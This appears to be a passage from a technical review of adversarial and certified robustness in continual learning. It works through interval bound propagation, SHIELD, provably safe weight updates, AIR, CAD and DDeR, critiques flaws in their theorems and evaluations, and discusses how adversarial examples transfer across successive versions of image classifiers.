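Finding the exact value is usually too slow. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, note that finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Faster methods calculate bounds guaranteed to contain every possible output, but these may be too wide.

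Interval bound propagation (IBP) is one of these faster methods. It replaces each pixel value with an interval and calculates the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could then take. If the inputs to a layer have midpoints $\mu$ and radii $r$, the layer's outputs have

$$\mu'=W\mu+b\qquad\qquad r'=|W|\,r$$

where $W$ holds the layer's weights, $|W|$ their absolute values and $b$ its constant terms. The activation function then acts on both ends of each interval, which works for any function that never decreases, such as ReLU.

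The two-input classifier from earlier sections has weights (1, −2) and gives the positive label when the score is above zero. The input (0.6, 0.2) scores 0.2. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the radius is $0.05\times(1+2)=0.15$, so every possible score lies between 0.05 and 0.35. All of these are positive, which certifies the label.

Now suppose a later task changes the weights to (1, −2.5). The clean score is 0.1, so the prediction stays the same. But the radius grows to 0.175, so the interval now runs from −0.075 to 0.275 and the certificate no longer holds. The prediction is also no longer robust, because the input (0.55, 0.25) scores −0.075.

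A network with several layers can lose its certificate without losing robustness. Suppose two hidden units both copy an input that lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the output subtracts one from the other. The output is always zero, but IBP treats the two units as independent and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. This excess width tends to grow from layer to layer. Training can reduce it by favouring weights that keep the intervals narrow. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best certified training methods still rely on IBP, but the networks they produce are generally much less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones.

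### How SHIELD works

SHIELD, which Krukowski and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in 2026, combines IBP with a hypernetwork, a network whose output is the weights of another network. Each task has an embedding, a short list of learned numbers $e_t$. The hypernetwork $\mathcal{H}$, with its own weights $\Phi$, turns the embedding into the weights of that task's classifier:

$$\theta_t=\mathcal{H}(e_t;\Phi)$$

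SHIELD therefore stores a single shared hypernetwork and an embedding of 24 to 512 numbers per task, and it needs no images from earlier tasks. Its main form is task-incremental, because it needs the task's identity to choose the right embedding.

For each training image, IBP gives a lower and an upper limit for every logit. The worst-case loss is the cross-entropy calculated from the lower limit for the correct class and the upper limits for all others. Suppose the "cat" logit of a cat picture lies between 1.0 and 2.0 and the "dog" logit between 0.2 and 1.4. The midpoints favour "cat", but the worst case compares 1.0 with 1.4, so the loss is high and training pushes the intervals apart. SHIELD mixes this with the ordinary loss:

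$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IBP}}=\kappa\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{worst}}$$

Wide intervals can destabilise early training, so each task starts with $\kappa=1$ and a radius of zero. The radius and the share of the worst-case loss then increase gradually.

All tasks share the hypernetwork, so learning a new one also changes the weights that it produces for old ones. A penalty limits this change:

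$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\left\|\mathcal{H}(e_s;\Phi^*)-\mathcal{H}(e_s;\Phi)\right\|^2$$

Here $\Phi^*$ is the hypernetwork before the current task $t$. Unlike EWC, this penalty treats every weight of an old classifier as equally important.

In an ablation, Krukowski and colleagues replaced the hypernetwork with a single classifier regularised with EWC but kept the interval training. Clean accuracy fell from 97.96% to 58.77% on Permuted MNIST and from 67.45% to 15.97% on Split-CIFAR100, so interval training doesn't prevent forgetting on its own.

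The last component is Interval MixUp, which blends pairs of training images as Mixup does, with a random weight $\lambda$ on the first image, and applies IBP around the blend with a reduced radius:

$$\varepsilon'=|2\lambda-1|\,\varepsilon$$

The loss counts the first image's label with weight $\lambda$ and the second's with weight $1-\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.9$, the radius is 80% of its full value. At $\lambda=0.5$, it is zero, because an image halfway between a cat and a dog need not keep either label under attack. Most of the random weights are close to 0 or 1, while TABA, the boundary method in the previous section, keeps its weights close to one half. The smaller radii also keep the intervals narrower as they pass through the network.

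### Do the certificates survive?

Krukowski and colleagues report verified accuracy in graphs, without exact figures. With Interval MixUp, verified accuracy was much higher than with plain interval training and close to clean accuracy on all four benchmarks. These results come from the best models trained with a single random seed. They cover all tasks seen up to each point in the sequence, so they are direct evidence that many certificates remained valid after later training.

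The size of the certified region matters as much as the percentage. On the digit datasets, SHIELD trained with a radius of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, while AutoAttack had a budget of 20/255. If the graphs use the training radius, the certificates cover only changes up to about an eighth of AutoAttack's limit.

The paper also contains a theorem about when a certificate survives an update. Let the margin $M$ be the lower limit of the correct class's logit minus the highest upper limit among the other classes, so that a positive margin means the image has a certificate. Theorem 3.1 states that an update $h$ to the classifier's weights preserves the certificate if

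$$\left\|f(x;\theta+h)-f(x;\theta)\right\|_\infty\le\tfrac12 M$$

The idea is that the correct logit can fall and a competing logit can rise by at most half the margin each. But the left side measures the change only at the unaltered image $x$, while the certificate has to cover every image within the budget.

The two-weight model used earlier to explain robustness forgetting is a counterexample. Its weights change from (1, 0) to (1, 3), the input is (1, 0) and $\varepsilon=0.3$. If the score is the correct class's logit and the other class's logit is fixed at zero, the margin before the update is 0.7. The update doesn't change the clean score, so the left side of the condition is 0, which is below 0.35. But an attacker can now lower the score to −0.2, so the certificate no longer holds.

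The error is in the proof as well as the wording. In the supplement, Krukowski and colleagues correctly note that the new logits at the clean image stay within the old limits, widened by the change at that image. They then assume that the limits can't move by more than this amount, which doesn't follow. In the example, this step would put the new lower limit at 0.7 or above, but it is −0.2.

One repair would be to measure the largest change in any logit over all images within the budget. In the example, that change is $3\times0.3=0.9$, so the repaired condition correctly fails. When the condition holds strictly, the network stays robust at that image, although IBP might still fail to prove this because its limits are wider.

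Krukowski and colleagues support the theorem empirically by reporting that 97.70% of samples on Permuted MNIST, 95.63% on Rotated MNIST and 99.00% on Split-CIFAR100 meet the condition after the final task. Because the condition is flawed, these percentages show that the penalty kept clean logits stable relative to the margins, but not that the certificates remained valid. The graphs of verified accuracy are better evidence of whether they did.

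### SHIELD under attack

The table shows final accuracy, in per cent, for SHIELD with Interval MixUp. The figures for Double Gradient Projection (DGP) come from Ru and colleagues.

| Dataset | DGP, AutoAttack | SHIELD, AutoAttack | SHIELD, PGD | SHIELD, FGSM | SHIELD, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 81.6 | 80.08 | 97.44 | 79.09 | 97.96 |
| Rotated MNIST | 81.6 | 82.91 | 97.88 | 83.03 | 98.32 |
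| Split-CIFAR100 | 36.6 | 63.08 | 62.39 | 46.48 | 67.45 |
| Split-miniImageNet | 32.1 | 57.90 | 58.47 | 54.10 | 62.67 |

Under AutoAttack, SHIELD is about level with DGP on the digit datasets and far ahead on the other two. Most of that lead comes from something other than interval training. On Split-CIFAR100, a version without the worst-case loss still reached 56.58%, so about 20 points of the 26-point lead must have other causes, such as the hypernetwork, ordinary MixUp or the different classifier. On a longer, 40-task sequence from TinyImageNet, SHIELD scored 51.78% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.37% for an undefended hypernetwork. The attack budget in both tests was only 2/255, which leaves even undefended networks with considerable accuracy.

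SHIELD forgets less than the main table in its paper suggests. The table gives clean backward transfer on Split-CIFAR100 as −0.41 for SHIELD and −0.13 for DGP, and Krukowski and colleagues describe SHIELD as slightly worse. But the two values appear to be in different units. Ru and colleagues report DGP's backward transfer as a fraction, so DGP lost 13 percentage points. SHIELD's values seem to be in percentage points, because the same column in one of the supplement's tables contains −8.39, which is impossible as a fraction, so SHIELD lost less than half a point. The −8.39 is for the version without the worst-case loss, so interval training seems to have reduced forgetting as well.

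The PGD results on digits are harder to accept. On Rotated MNIST, SHIELD scored 97.88% under 100 steps of PGD but only 83.03% under the single step of FGSM. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the low FGSM scores to a mismatch between the attack's budget and the training radius, but FGSM was still the most damaging attack in another of their experiments, which removed the mismatch. In that experiment, a smaller version of SHIELD, trained on Rotated MNIST at FGSM's own budget of 25/255, scored 82.21% under FGSM, 92.76% under PGD and 90.36% under AutoAttack.

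A more likely explanation is that PGD had a very small budget. Krukowski and colleagues took their attack settings from Ru and colleagues, who list two values for PGD on digits, 2/255 and 40/255, without defining the symbols. Readers would usually take the first as the step size and the second as the budget. In their TinyImageNet experiment, however, Krukowski and colleagues use the second symbol for the step size. If they did the same on digits, the budget was 2/255, and PGD could change each pixel value by less than a tenth of what FGSM could.

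Results for an undefended hypernetwork fit this explanation. When it was not given the task's identity, its accuracy on Permuted MNIST was 89.16% under PGD, 12.02% under FGSM and 3.96% under AutoAttack. PGD at a realistic budget should have lowered accuracy far more. Ru and colleagues' results fit the larger budget better, since PGD reduced GPM's accuracy from 97.2% to 72.9%. The PGD scores of SHIELD and DGP are therefore probably not comparable.

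On Split-miniImageNet, SHIELD without Interval MixUp scored 56.22% under AutoAttack and 53.08% under FGSM, a gap several times larger than the standard deviations. The listed budget is 2/255 for both attacks, so AutoAttack should find at least as many errors as FGSM. A small PGD budget doesn't explain this result. Gradient masking could, but so could a difference in how the two attacks were run.

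Gradient masking can't explain verified accuracy, because the proof that an image is robust within the certified radius doesn't rely on attacks. Masking remains possible beyond that radius. The evidence against it is strongest on Permuted MNIST, where SHIELD scored 79.76% under AutoAttack and the undefended hypernetwork scored 3.96% in the same test. AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, so masking is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

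In that test, SHIELD isn't given the task, so it runs the image through every task's classifier and uses the most confident one. This works much less well on natural images. On Split-CIFAR100, SHIELD reached 23.11% clean accuracy and 15.17% under AutoAttack, compared with 21.15% and 10.57% for the undefended hypernetwork. Krukowski and colleagues describe SHIELD as the first method with substantial certified robustness in the class-incremental setting, but their results for that setting are all accuracies under attack. A certificate for one classifier also doesn't cover the choice between classifiers, so an attacker could leave the correct classifier's prediction unchanged and make another task's classifier more confident.

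### Keeping weights inside a safe region

SHIELD's penalty discourages harmful updates but doesn't rule them out. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, set a hard limit instead. After each task, they compute a region $T$ around the current weights in which a stated property is certain to hold:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(\theta',x,y)\right]\le\delta\qquad\text{for every }\theta'\in T$$

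In the continual learning experiments, $\phi$ is the error on the old task and $\delta$ is the highest error allowed. The region is a box, with a separate lower and upper limit for each weight. IBP can check such a box by holding the image fixed and letting the weights vary.

The earlier two-input classifier, with weights (1, −2), gives the input (0.6, 0.2) a score of 0.2. If each weight may move by up to 0.2, the score can change by at most $0.2\times(0.6+0.2)=0.16$. The score stays between 0.04 and 0.36, so every set of weights in this box of allowed values gives the correct answer. If a training update would move the weights to (1, −2.5), the method resets the second weight to its limit, −2.2. With several old tasks, the weights have to stay where all the boxes overlap, which leaves less room for learning unless the method can recompute the boxes from stored examples.

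The guarantee holds for any training algorithm and any new data, even data chosen by an attacker. It is a guarantee about average accuracy on the old task, which the method has to estimate from a finite sample. With $N$ independent examples, the true accuracy is below the certified sample accuracy by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\beta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\beta$. For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this is 3.9 percentage points, so a certified minimum of 90% on the sample becomes 86.1% for the task as a whole. The examples must not have influenced the choice of box, or the estimate will be too optimistic.

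Nothing guarantees that the network can learn the new task. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for large boxes, but the search tends to widen the limits on weights that hardly affect the output and freeze the ones that later tasks need. In a class-incremental test on Split-MNIST, accuracy on the second task was only 20%. It rose to 73% when some of the second task's data was used in advance to choose which weights to leave free. Without such data, the best result was 39%.

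The experiments also don't certify resistance to adversarial examples. The box in the example above contains the weights (0.8, −2.2), which give the clean input a score of 0.04. An attacker with a budget of 0.05 can lower this to −0.11. To keep every score positive under that attack, the box would have to shrink so that each weight could move by only about 0.05 instead of 0.2. The framework would allow certifying robustness to such attacks, but Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues don't test this.

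Their largest fully certified network, used for Split-MNIST, has only two convolutional layers and one dense layer. On Split-CIFAR10, they trained a ResNet-18 on the first task and then updated only its classifier. In the language experiments, they updated a single linear layer on top of fixed embeddings. IBP's bounds widen with depth, so the early layers of a deep network would have almost no room to change. The computation is manageable, since training on two Split-MNIST tasks took 43 seconds, compared with 16 for ordinary training.

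InterContiNet, an earlier method from 2022, also keeps weights inside intervals. It starts with wide intervals and shrinks them until accuracy is high enough. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues consider it numerically unstable and prone to intervals that collapse to almost zero width. It took 70 seconds on the same two tasks. It also does not account for the error in estimating accuracy from a finite sample.

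Krukowski, Bielawska and colleagues (2024) tried to make InterContiNet easier to train with *HINT*, which places the intervals on a hypernetwork's task embeddings. These have far fewer dimensions than the weights. In the task-incremental setting, this raised clean accuracy from 72.64% to 90.91% on Split-CIFAR10 and from 42.0% to 79.23% on Split-CIFAR100. But HINT's guarantee against forgetting assumes that the final hypernetwork still solves every old task, and only a penalty keeps the hypernetwork from changing too much. Krukowski and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only while this penalty is effective. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues call the method "not strictly sound" for the same reason, and the objection applies equally to SHIELD.

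## Training against one attack type after another

In the experiments so far, the tasks changed while the type of attack stayed the same. A defender may also have to update the network for each new attack while the classes stay fixed. Training against a new attack can erase resistance to an earlier one. This problem is closest to the domain-incremental setting.

The strictest measure of success is union accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every attack in a set. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy, union accuracy can range from 20% to 60%, depending on how often they fool the network on the same images.

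### What makes an attack new

Some new attacks are only new algorithms for searching within the same perturbation budget $\varepsilon$. A network that is robust within $\varepsilon$ resists all of them, including those not yet invented, so if a new algorithm succeeds, the network was not fully robust before.

Other attacks make changes outside the old budget. A spatial attack shifts pixels slightly sideways, and a colour attack maps the image's colours to slightly different ones. A model that is perfectly robust within the old budget may still be vulnerable to both.

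The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets also differ in this way. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 each, which moves the image a straight-line (ℓ2) distance of about 1.74. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 cannot do this but can change a single value by 0.5, about sixteen times the ℓ∞ limit.

### AIR and the order of attacks

In *Defense without Forgetting*, Zhou and Hua (2024) trained networks on sequences of clean images, FGSM and PGD. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, after training on both attacks. AIR (anisotropic and isotropic replay) is their method.

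| Method | FGSM first: FGSM | FGSM first: PGD | PGD first: FGSM | PGD first: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 34.90 | 35.21 | 60.24 | 17.14 |
| AIR | 53.39 | 44.12 | 52.26 | 43.00 |
| Joint training on both attacks | 49.81 | 42.56 | 49.81 | 42.56 |

Networks forgot more when they trained on the harder attack (PGD) first and the easier one (FGSM) second than in the reverse order. The difference was extreme on MNIST, where accuracy under PGD fell to 2.56% after training on FGSM, while accuracy under FGSM was still 96.48% after training on PGD. Zhou and Hua suggest that networks easily overfit to simple attacks.

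This may have little to do with the order of training. Mądry and colleagues had already found that FGSM training with large perturbation budgets gives no robustness to PGD, so a network trained only on FGSM would be a useful control. A defender would also have little reason to switch from PGD to FGSM, since PGD can produce every perturbation that FGSM can. In a more realistic case from the same study, a robust network later trains on clean images. Its final accuracy under PGD was 15.19% on CIFAR-10, compared with 44.86% for joint training.

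AIR stores no images from earlier attacks. It uses the previous network as a teacher and compares the two networks on altered copies of the newly attacked images. One copy adds random noise $r$ and then a random transformation $\mathcal{T}$, such as a rotation or crop. The other blends two images from the batch:

$$x_{\text{IR}}=\mathcal{T}(x+\lambda r)\qquad\qquad x_{\text{AR}}=\alpha x+(1-\alpha)x',\quad \alpha\in[0.3,\,0.7]$$

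AIR uses a distillation loss to keep the new network's outputs on both copies of each attacked image close to the previous network's. It doesn't distil on the attacked images themselves, because the previous network may misclassify them and the new network has to learn their true labels. The noise and transformations also break up the attack's pattern. A further term keeps the new network's outputs on each attacked image close to its outputs on the noisy copy.

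Zhou and Hua argue that this protects against old attacks because all attacked versions of an image lie close to the original. Their argument is plausible for FGSM and PGD, which share a perturbation budget, but applies less clearly to spatial or colour attacks.

AIR slightly outperformed joint training in the table. Zhou and Hua think learning one attack may be useful pre-training for the next. AIR's extra transformations and blends could also explain the result, so a fair comparison would add them to joint training too. Zhou and Hua left out AutoAttack on the grounds that researchers use it for evaluation and not for training, but it would have been useful for their own evaluation.

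### Limiting how far attacks move the logits

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that has already deployed a robust model when researchers publish a new type of attack. The company has a short grace period to update the model. Before the update, the model should have at least some resistance to the new attack, and afterwards it should resist all known attacks well.

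Their method starts from a bound on the difference between a network's losses under two attacks. Let $r_k(x)$ be the largest ℓ2 distance by which attack $k$ can move the logits of image $x$, and let $\bar r_k$ be the average of this distance over a random sample of images. The following then holds with high probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_1-\mathcal{L}_2\le M\,(\bar r_1+\bar r_2)+D$$

The constant $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the logits, and $D$ accounts for the finite sample. The main step uses the triangle inequality. If one attack can move an image's logits by at most 0.4 and the other by at most 1.1, the logits of the two attacked versions differ by at most 1.5.

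This suggests penalising the distance itself. Adversarial ℓ2 regularisation (ALR) adds $\lambda\bar r$ to the training loss, where $\lambda$ is an adjustable weight and $\bar r$ is the average distance over the training images for the attack currently in use. ALR is very similar to the second term of TRADES, but it measures distance between logits, whereas TRADES compares probabilities.

The bound gives limited support for the claim that ALR prevents forgetting. As Dai and colleagues acknowledge, it compares two attacks on the same network, not one attack before and after an update. If training uses only the newest attack, ALR shrinks only that attack's term, and the old attack's term can still grow. The difference between the losses can also be small even when both are high.

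### Four attacks in sequence

In the main experiment, Dai and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against ℓ2 attacks, then fine-tuned it for ten epochs (passes over the data) after introducing each of three new attacks: spatial, ℓ∞ and colour. They used AutoAttack to test robustness to ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks.

They compared three ways of updating the network. The simplest trains only on the new attack. A method adapted from Croce and Hein picks one known attack for each batch, choosing attacks that cause more errors more often. The third, which takes the most computation, runs every known attack on each image and trains on the worst result. The table shows final accuracies in per cent and total training hours. For the sequential methods, the hours are the sum of the reported times for all four stages.

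| Training | ℓ2 | Spatial | ℓ∞ | Colour | Union | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New attack only | 66.47 | 3.93 | 29.60 | 69.03 | 2.49 | 16.1 |
| New attack only, with ALR | 61.58 | 25.77 | 27.43 | 69.26 | 19.20 | 27.9 |
| One attack per batch | 68.76 | 44.81 | 36.02 | 68.05 | 29.44 | 15.7 |
| One attack per batch, with ALR | 68.14 | 58.50 | 36.39 | 72.35 | 34.92 | 26.9 |
| Worst attack per image | 66.21 | 57.53 | 37.77 | 69.32 | 36.02 | 26.8 |
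| From scratch, worst attack per image | – | – | – | – | 37.44 | 61.1 |

Without ALR or replay of old attacks, the network's accuracy under spatial attacks fell from 54.5% just after it learned them to 11.17% after the ℓ∞ stage and 3.93% at the end. But learning a related attack can restore lost robustness. Spatial training reduced accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 69.7% to 45.45%, and ℓ∞ training then brought it back to 70.53%.

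ALR raised union accuracy by 5.5 points when the network trained on one attack per batch. It also cut the total time to less than half that of the most robust network trained from scratch, but its union accuracy was 2.5 points lower. Training from scratch with one randomly chosen attack per batch took only 13.2 hours but reached just 30.76% union accuracy.

Sequential training on the worst attack per image, without ALR, took as long overall as the best ALR method and had slightly higher union accuracy. ALR shortens updates but nearly doubles the initial training, from 8.7 to 17.2 hours. The last update took 3.4 hours with ALR and 8.5 hours with the worst-attack method, a difference that matters to a company that wants to fix a deployed model quickly.

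ALR's clearest benefit came before the network had been trained on the new attacks. In a network trained only on ℓ2 attacks, it raised accuracy under spatial attacks from 2.08% to 48.23% and under colour attacks from 44.94% to 65.46%, while clean accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. This added robustness makes the network less vulnerable during the grace period.

Random noise can replace the attack in the penalty during initial training, but it often reduced union accuracy when Dai and colleagues used it for fine-tuning. They also introduced the attacks in the order ℓ∞, spatial, colour and ℓ2, and tested two other datasets. The trends were broadly similar, though the size of the gain varied. On both other datasets, retraining from scratch gave better results than fine-tuning.

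### A separate defence model

AIR and regularised continual robust training change the deployed classifier, which usually lowers its accuracy on clean images. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (Wang, Ling and colleagues, 2023) leaves that classifier, the target model, unchanged. Its system, CAD, adds a defence model for attacked images and a small third network that computes from each image how much weight to give each model's logits.

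The defence model first trains on a large set of PGD examples. Its feature layers then stay frozen, and each new attack adds a fresh set of outputs to its classifier. With $N$ classes, an image of class $y$ under attack number $i$ gets the label

$$y^i=y+N\times i$$

On CIFAR-10, "dog" is class 5, counting from zero, so a dog image altered by the second new attack is class 25. At test time, the system divides the predicted class number by 10 and takes the remainder, 5, which is "dog".

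CAD needs only ten labelled examples per class for each new attack. To avoid overfitting to so few examples, the initial training leaves room in the feature space for future classes. CAD also stores each class's average features under each attack and replays these instead of images.

On ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, CAD was 82% to 84% accurate under nine ℓ∞ attacks. On clean images it was 88.1% accurate, compared with 89.8% for the target model alone. The best adversarially trained network in the comparison reached 69% to 72% under attack and 78.8% on clean images. CAD did less well when the attacks varied more. On CIFAR-10, its average accuracy over all attacks seen so far fell from 94.5% to 78.2% after eight new attacks with four kinds of budget. The best competing method ended at 75.3%.

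These figures depend on what the attacker knows. Wang, Ling and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the target model's design and training data but not that there is a defence, so every attacked image is aimed only at that model. They criticise AIR's poor accuracy, but the two sets of results can't be compared directly because AIR was tested against white-box attacks, which are much harder to resist.

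### Routing images to different defences

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and Qian, 2025) describes DDeR, a method intended to reduce forgetting by giving each attack its own path through the network. DDeR starts from a frozen CLIP model, which was trained to match images with text, and adds small trainable modules called experts. Each attack gets a router, a single layer that chooses a few experts and combines their outputs. All attacks share the experts, so new training can still interfere with old defences. To limit this, DDeR averages the new parameter values of the most active experts with their stored old ones.

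At test time, nobody tells the system which attack it faces. Another component therefore compares the image's features with a learned text description of each attack and picks the router with the closest match. To train it without old images, DDeR stores the mean $\mu_k$ and covariance $\Sigma_k$ of the features for each earlier attack $k$ and generates artificial ones:

$$f_k=\mu_k+L_kz,\qquad L_kL_k^\top=\Sigma_k$$

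where $z$ is random noise from a standard normal distribution.

On ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-class benchmark, DDeR was trained against five attacks in sequence: FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The table shows final accuracies in per cent. SSEAT, from *Sustainable Self-evolution Adversarial Training* (2024), is an earlier method that stores past examples and uses distillation.

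| Method | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | DeepFool | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential baseline | 48.22 | 49.73 | 46.46 | 50.38 | 58.13 | 49.33 |
| SSEAT | 56.84 | 57.36 | 58.75 | 59.41 | 59.07 | 61.01 |
| DDeR | 68.56 | 67.38 | 68.53 | 68.49 | 69.79 | 70.34 |

DDeR leads by a wide margin and trains only about 58,000 weights, compared with at least 82 million for the other methods. But the reported figures can't be true robust accuracies. The baseline scores almost nine points higher under DeepFool than on clean images. DeepFool and CW also have no fixed limit on how much they can change an image, so they should fool almost any network they attack directly, yet DDeR loses less than two points under either.

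The attacked test images were most likely made in advance against another network. If so, the results measure how well DDeR recognises a fixed set of attacked images, which is much easier than resisting an attacker who targets DDeR itself.

Another test covered ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, where ℓ1 attacks limit the sum of all changes. DDeR's union accuracy was 38.21%, compared with 36.94% for SSEAT. For all seven methods tested, the union accuracy equals the accuracy under ℓ1 attacks, which is the lowest of the three. The paper therefore seems to report this lowest accuracy instead of checking each image against all three attacks, so the true union accuracy may be lower.

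### Learning from ten examples per class

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, also assume that the defender gets only a few examples of each attack, but they update the classifier itself. Before any attack arrives, a margin loss pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries to leave room for attacked ones. During later updates, the method replays artificial features of earlier attacks. It draws them from a mixture of normal distributions, which fitted the real features better than a single normal distribution did. A balancing loss keeps any one attack from dominating the updates.

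*Supplementary Materials for “Robustness Under Data Scarcity”* (2026) reports results for a sequence of ten attacks on ImageNet-1K with ten examples per class. The paper's method had an accuracy of 25% to 28% under each attack and 50.26% on clean images, compared with 20% to 23% and 40.16% for SSEAT. In a test with five attacks where SSEAT used the same pre-training, the paper's method led by two to four points under attack but still by 11 points on clean images.

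Reordering the five attacks changed accuracy under each by less than two percentage points, so order mattered far less than in Zhou and Hua's experiments. But this may again reflect how the attacked images were made. The method's accuracy under DeepFool was 32.11%, when a direct attack should bring it close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the supplement reports 70.77% accuracy under AutoAttack after training on ten examples per class, close to the 75.28% of the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison. If the attack budget was the same in both, such accuracy from so little data would be extraordinary for a white-box test.

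### If the attacker knows the defence

Of these methods, regularised continual robust training has the best evidence of robustness against an informed attacker. It produces a single ordinary network, and Dai and colleagues used AutoAttack for the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ tests. AIR also produces a single network, so a stronger test would be easy to run on it.

CAD's more obvious weakness is that its protection depends on the small network that selects which model to use, since the target model has almost no accuracy under attack. An attacker who knows about that network could look for a change to the image that fools the target model and also makes the small network classify the image as clean. All three networks are differentiable, so the attacker could use PGD directly on the combined system. CAD might resist such an attack, but the published tests don't show that it does.

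An attacker could also try to make DDeR send an image to the wrong router. Picking a single router and only a few experts creates abrupt switches that gradients can't capture, so a fair test would need both PGD and attacks that use only the system's outputs. The supplement to the few-shot paper leaves learnable and adaptive attacks to future work.

### Noticing the attack in the first place

All these methods require the defender to learn of each new attack, but they differ in what the defender must have. AIR and regularised continual robust training generate new adversarial examples as the weights change, so the defender needs the attack algorithm. That is realistic when researchers publish their code. CAD can work with a few examples, which are expected to come from web crawlers, security staff and users.

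A secret attack is harder to deal with because successful adversarial examples look normal to people. Someone has to notice that the model made a mistake, realise that an attack caused it, and supply the right label. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach would need a monitoring system that can detect unknown attacks and recreate them for training. None of the experiments measures how often such a system would miss an attack or how long it would take to respond.

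Wrong labels would also matter, because with ten examples per class, one mislabelled example is a tenth of the defence's training data for that class under the new attack. Anyone who can submit examples could mislabel them on purpose.

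## Attacks that exploit the sequence of updates

Attackers can exploit a model that keeps learning in two ways that aren't possible with a fixed model. They can build adversarial examples on an old version and use them on the current one, or they can corrupt the training data for the next update.

### Adversarial examples made on an earlier version

Kim and Lee measured how well adversarial examples still work after updates in the class-incremental setting. They attacked test images using the network from each earlier stage, then tested the final-stage network on the altered images. The experiment covered four undefended replay methods: iCaRL, GDumb (which trains only on its stored images), and two variants of experience replay called ER-ACE and ER-AML.

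The success rate counts only images that the final network classifies correctly before the attack, so ordinary forgetting doesn't inflate it. The table gives success rates in per cent on Split-CIFAR100, with ten stages of ten classes and a budget of 8/255. "Direct" means the attacker used the final network itself.

| Method | PGD, from stage 1 | PGD, from stage 9 | PGD, direct | AutoAttack, from stage 1 | AutoAttack, from stage 9 | AutoAttack, direct |
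|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iCaRL | 70.2 | 85.7 | 89.1 | 64.8 | 66.3 | 92.8 |
| GDumb | 70.6 | 98.0 | 94.4 | 11.0 | 72.7 | 96.8 |
| ER-ACE | 84.0 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 44.3 | 48.7 | 86.2 |
| ER-AML | 73.6 | 73.7 | 78.3 | 27.3 | 37.5 | 83.5 |

After nine updates, PGD examples made against the first network still fooled the final one on 70% to 84% of images. AutoAttack's examples transferred much less well, although AutoAttack was the stronger attack when used directly. This is probably because AutoAttack stops at the first change that fools the old network. The image may lie just beyond that network's decision boundary, so a small shift of the boundary can undo the attack. AutoAttack's weaker transfer doesn't help the defender much, because an attacker can use PGD instead.

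Kim and Lee also report that examples from more recent stages transfer better, but this holds for iCaRL and not for ER-ACE under PGD. The comparison is uneven because the examples from stage 1 cover only the first ten classes, while those from stage 9 cover ninety.

The results on Split-MNIST are harder to interpret. Adversarial examples from iCaRL's first stage succeeded on 77.4% of images, compared with 95.3% for a direct attack. For the other three methods, even direct attacks succeeded on less than 20%, although undefended networks normally fail at the perturbation budget used (0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1).

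### Shared history and declining robustness

One of Kim and Lee's two explanations for the transfer is that successive versions of a model resemble each other. On Split-MNIST, examples transferred better when the earlier network's weights and internal features were closer to those of the final network.

The study doesn't include a separately trained network of the same design, which would show how much of the transfer depends on a shared training history. In its usual form, GDumb retrains from scratch on its stored images at every stage, yet PGD examples from its first stage transferred as well as iCaRL's, so similar data and the same architecture may be enough for transfer.

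Adversarial examples transfer better to the next stage's network than to the previous one's, which similarity alone can't explain because it is the same in both directions. With iCaRL on Split-MNIST, PGD examples from stage 4 fooled the stage 5 network 94.1% of the time, while examples from stage 5 fooled the stage 4 network 84.3% of the time. The other three methods showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Kim and Lee conclude that the network also becomes less robust at each stage. They base this on the growth in its input gradients described earlier, but forgetting could also cause that growth.

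Adversarial training reduced the problem but did not solve it. Kim and Lee tested TABA, FLAIR and FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR100 and found that FGSM examples from stage 9 still succeeded almost 50% of the time. They call for defences designed for this threat. But the methods they tested are also weak against direct attacks. Cho and colleagues' results for FLAIR+ on Split-CIFAR10 imply that PGD succeeds 46% of the time. The transferred attacks may therefore reveal nothing new about the defences.

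### Why targeted examples stop working

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, found that existing adversarial examples often fail after a few updates. This seems to contradict the results above, but they studied only targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network gives one particular wrong label.

Suppose an attack changes a picture of a cat so that the old network gives "truck" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.3. After an update that adds buses, the network might give "bus" 0.5, "truck" 0.3 and "cat" 0.2. The attack no longer produces its target, "truck", but the network still misclassifies the picture, so Kim and Lee would count the attack as a success.

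Liu and colleagues attribute the failures to the way learning new classes shifts the regions that the network assigns to all the old ones. An altered image that used to fall in the target's region may now fall in another class's region or back in its correct one, because the change needed to reach the target now differs in both direction and size.

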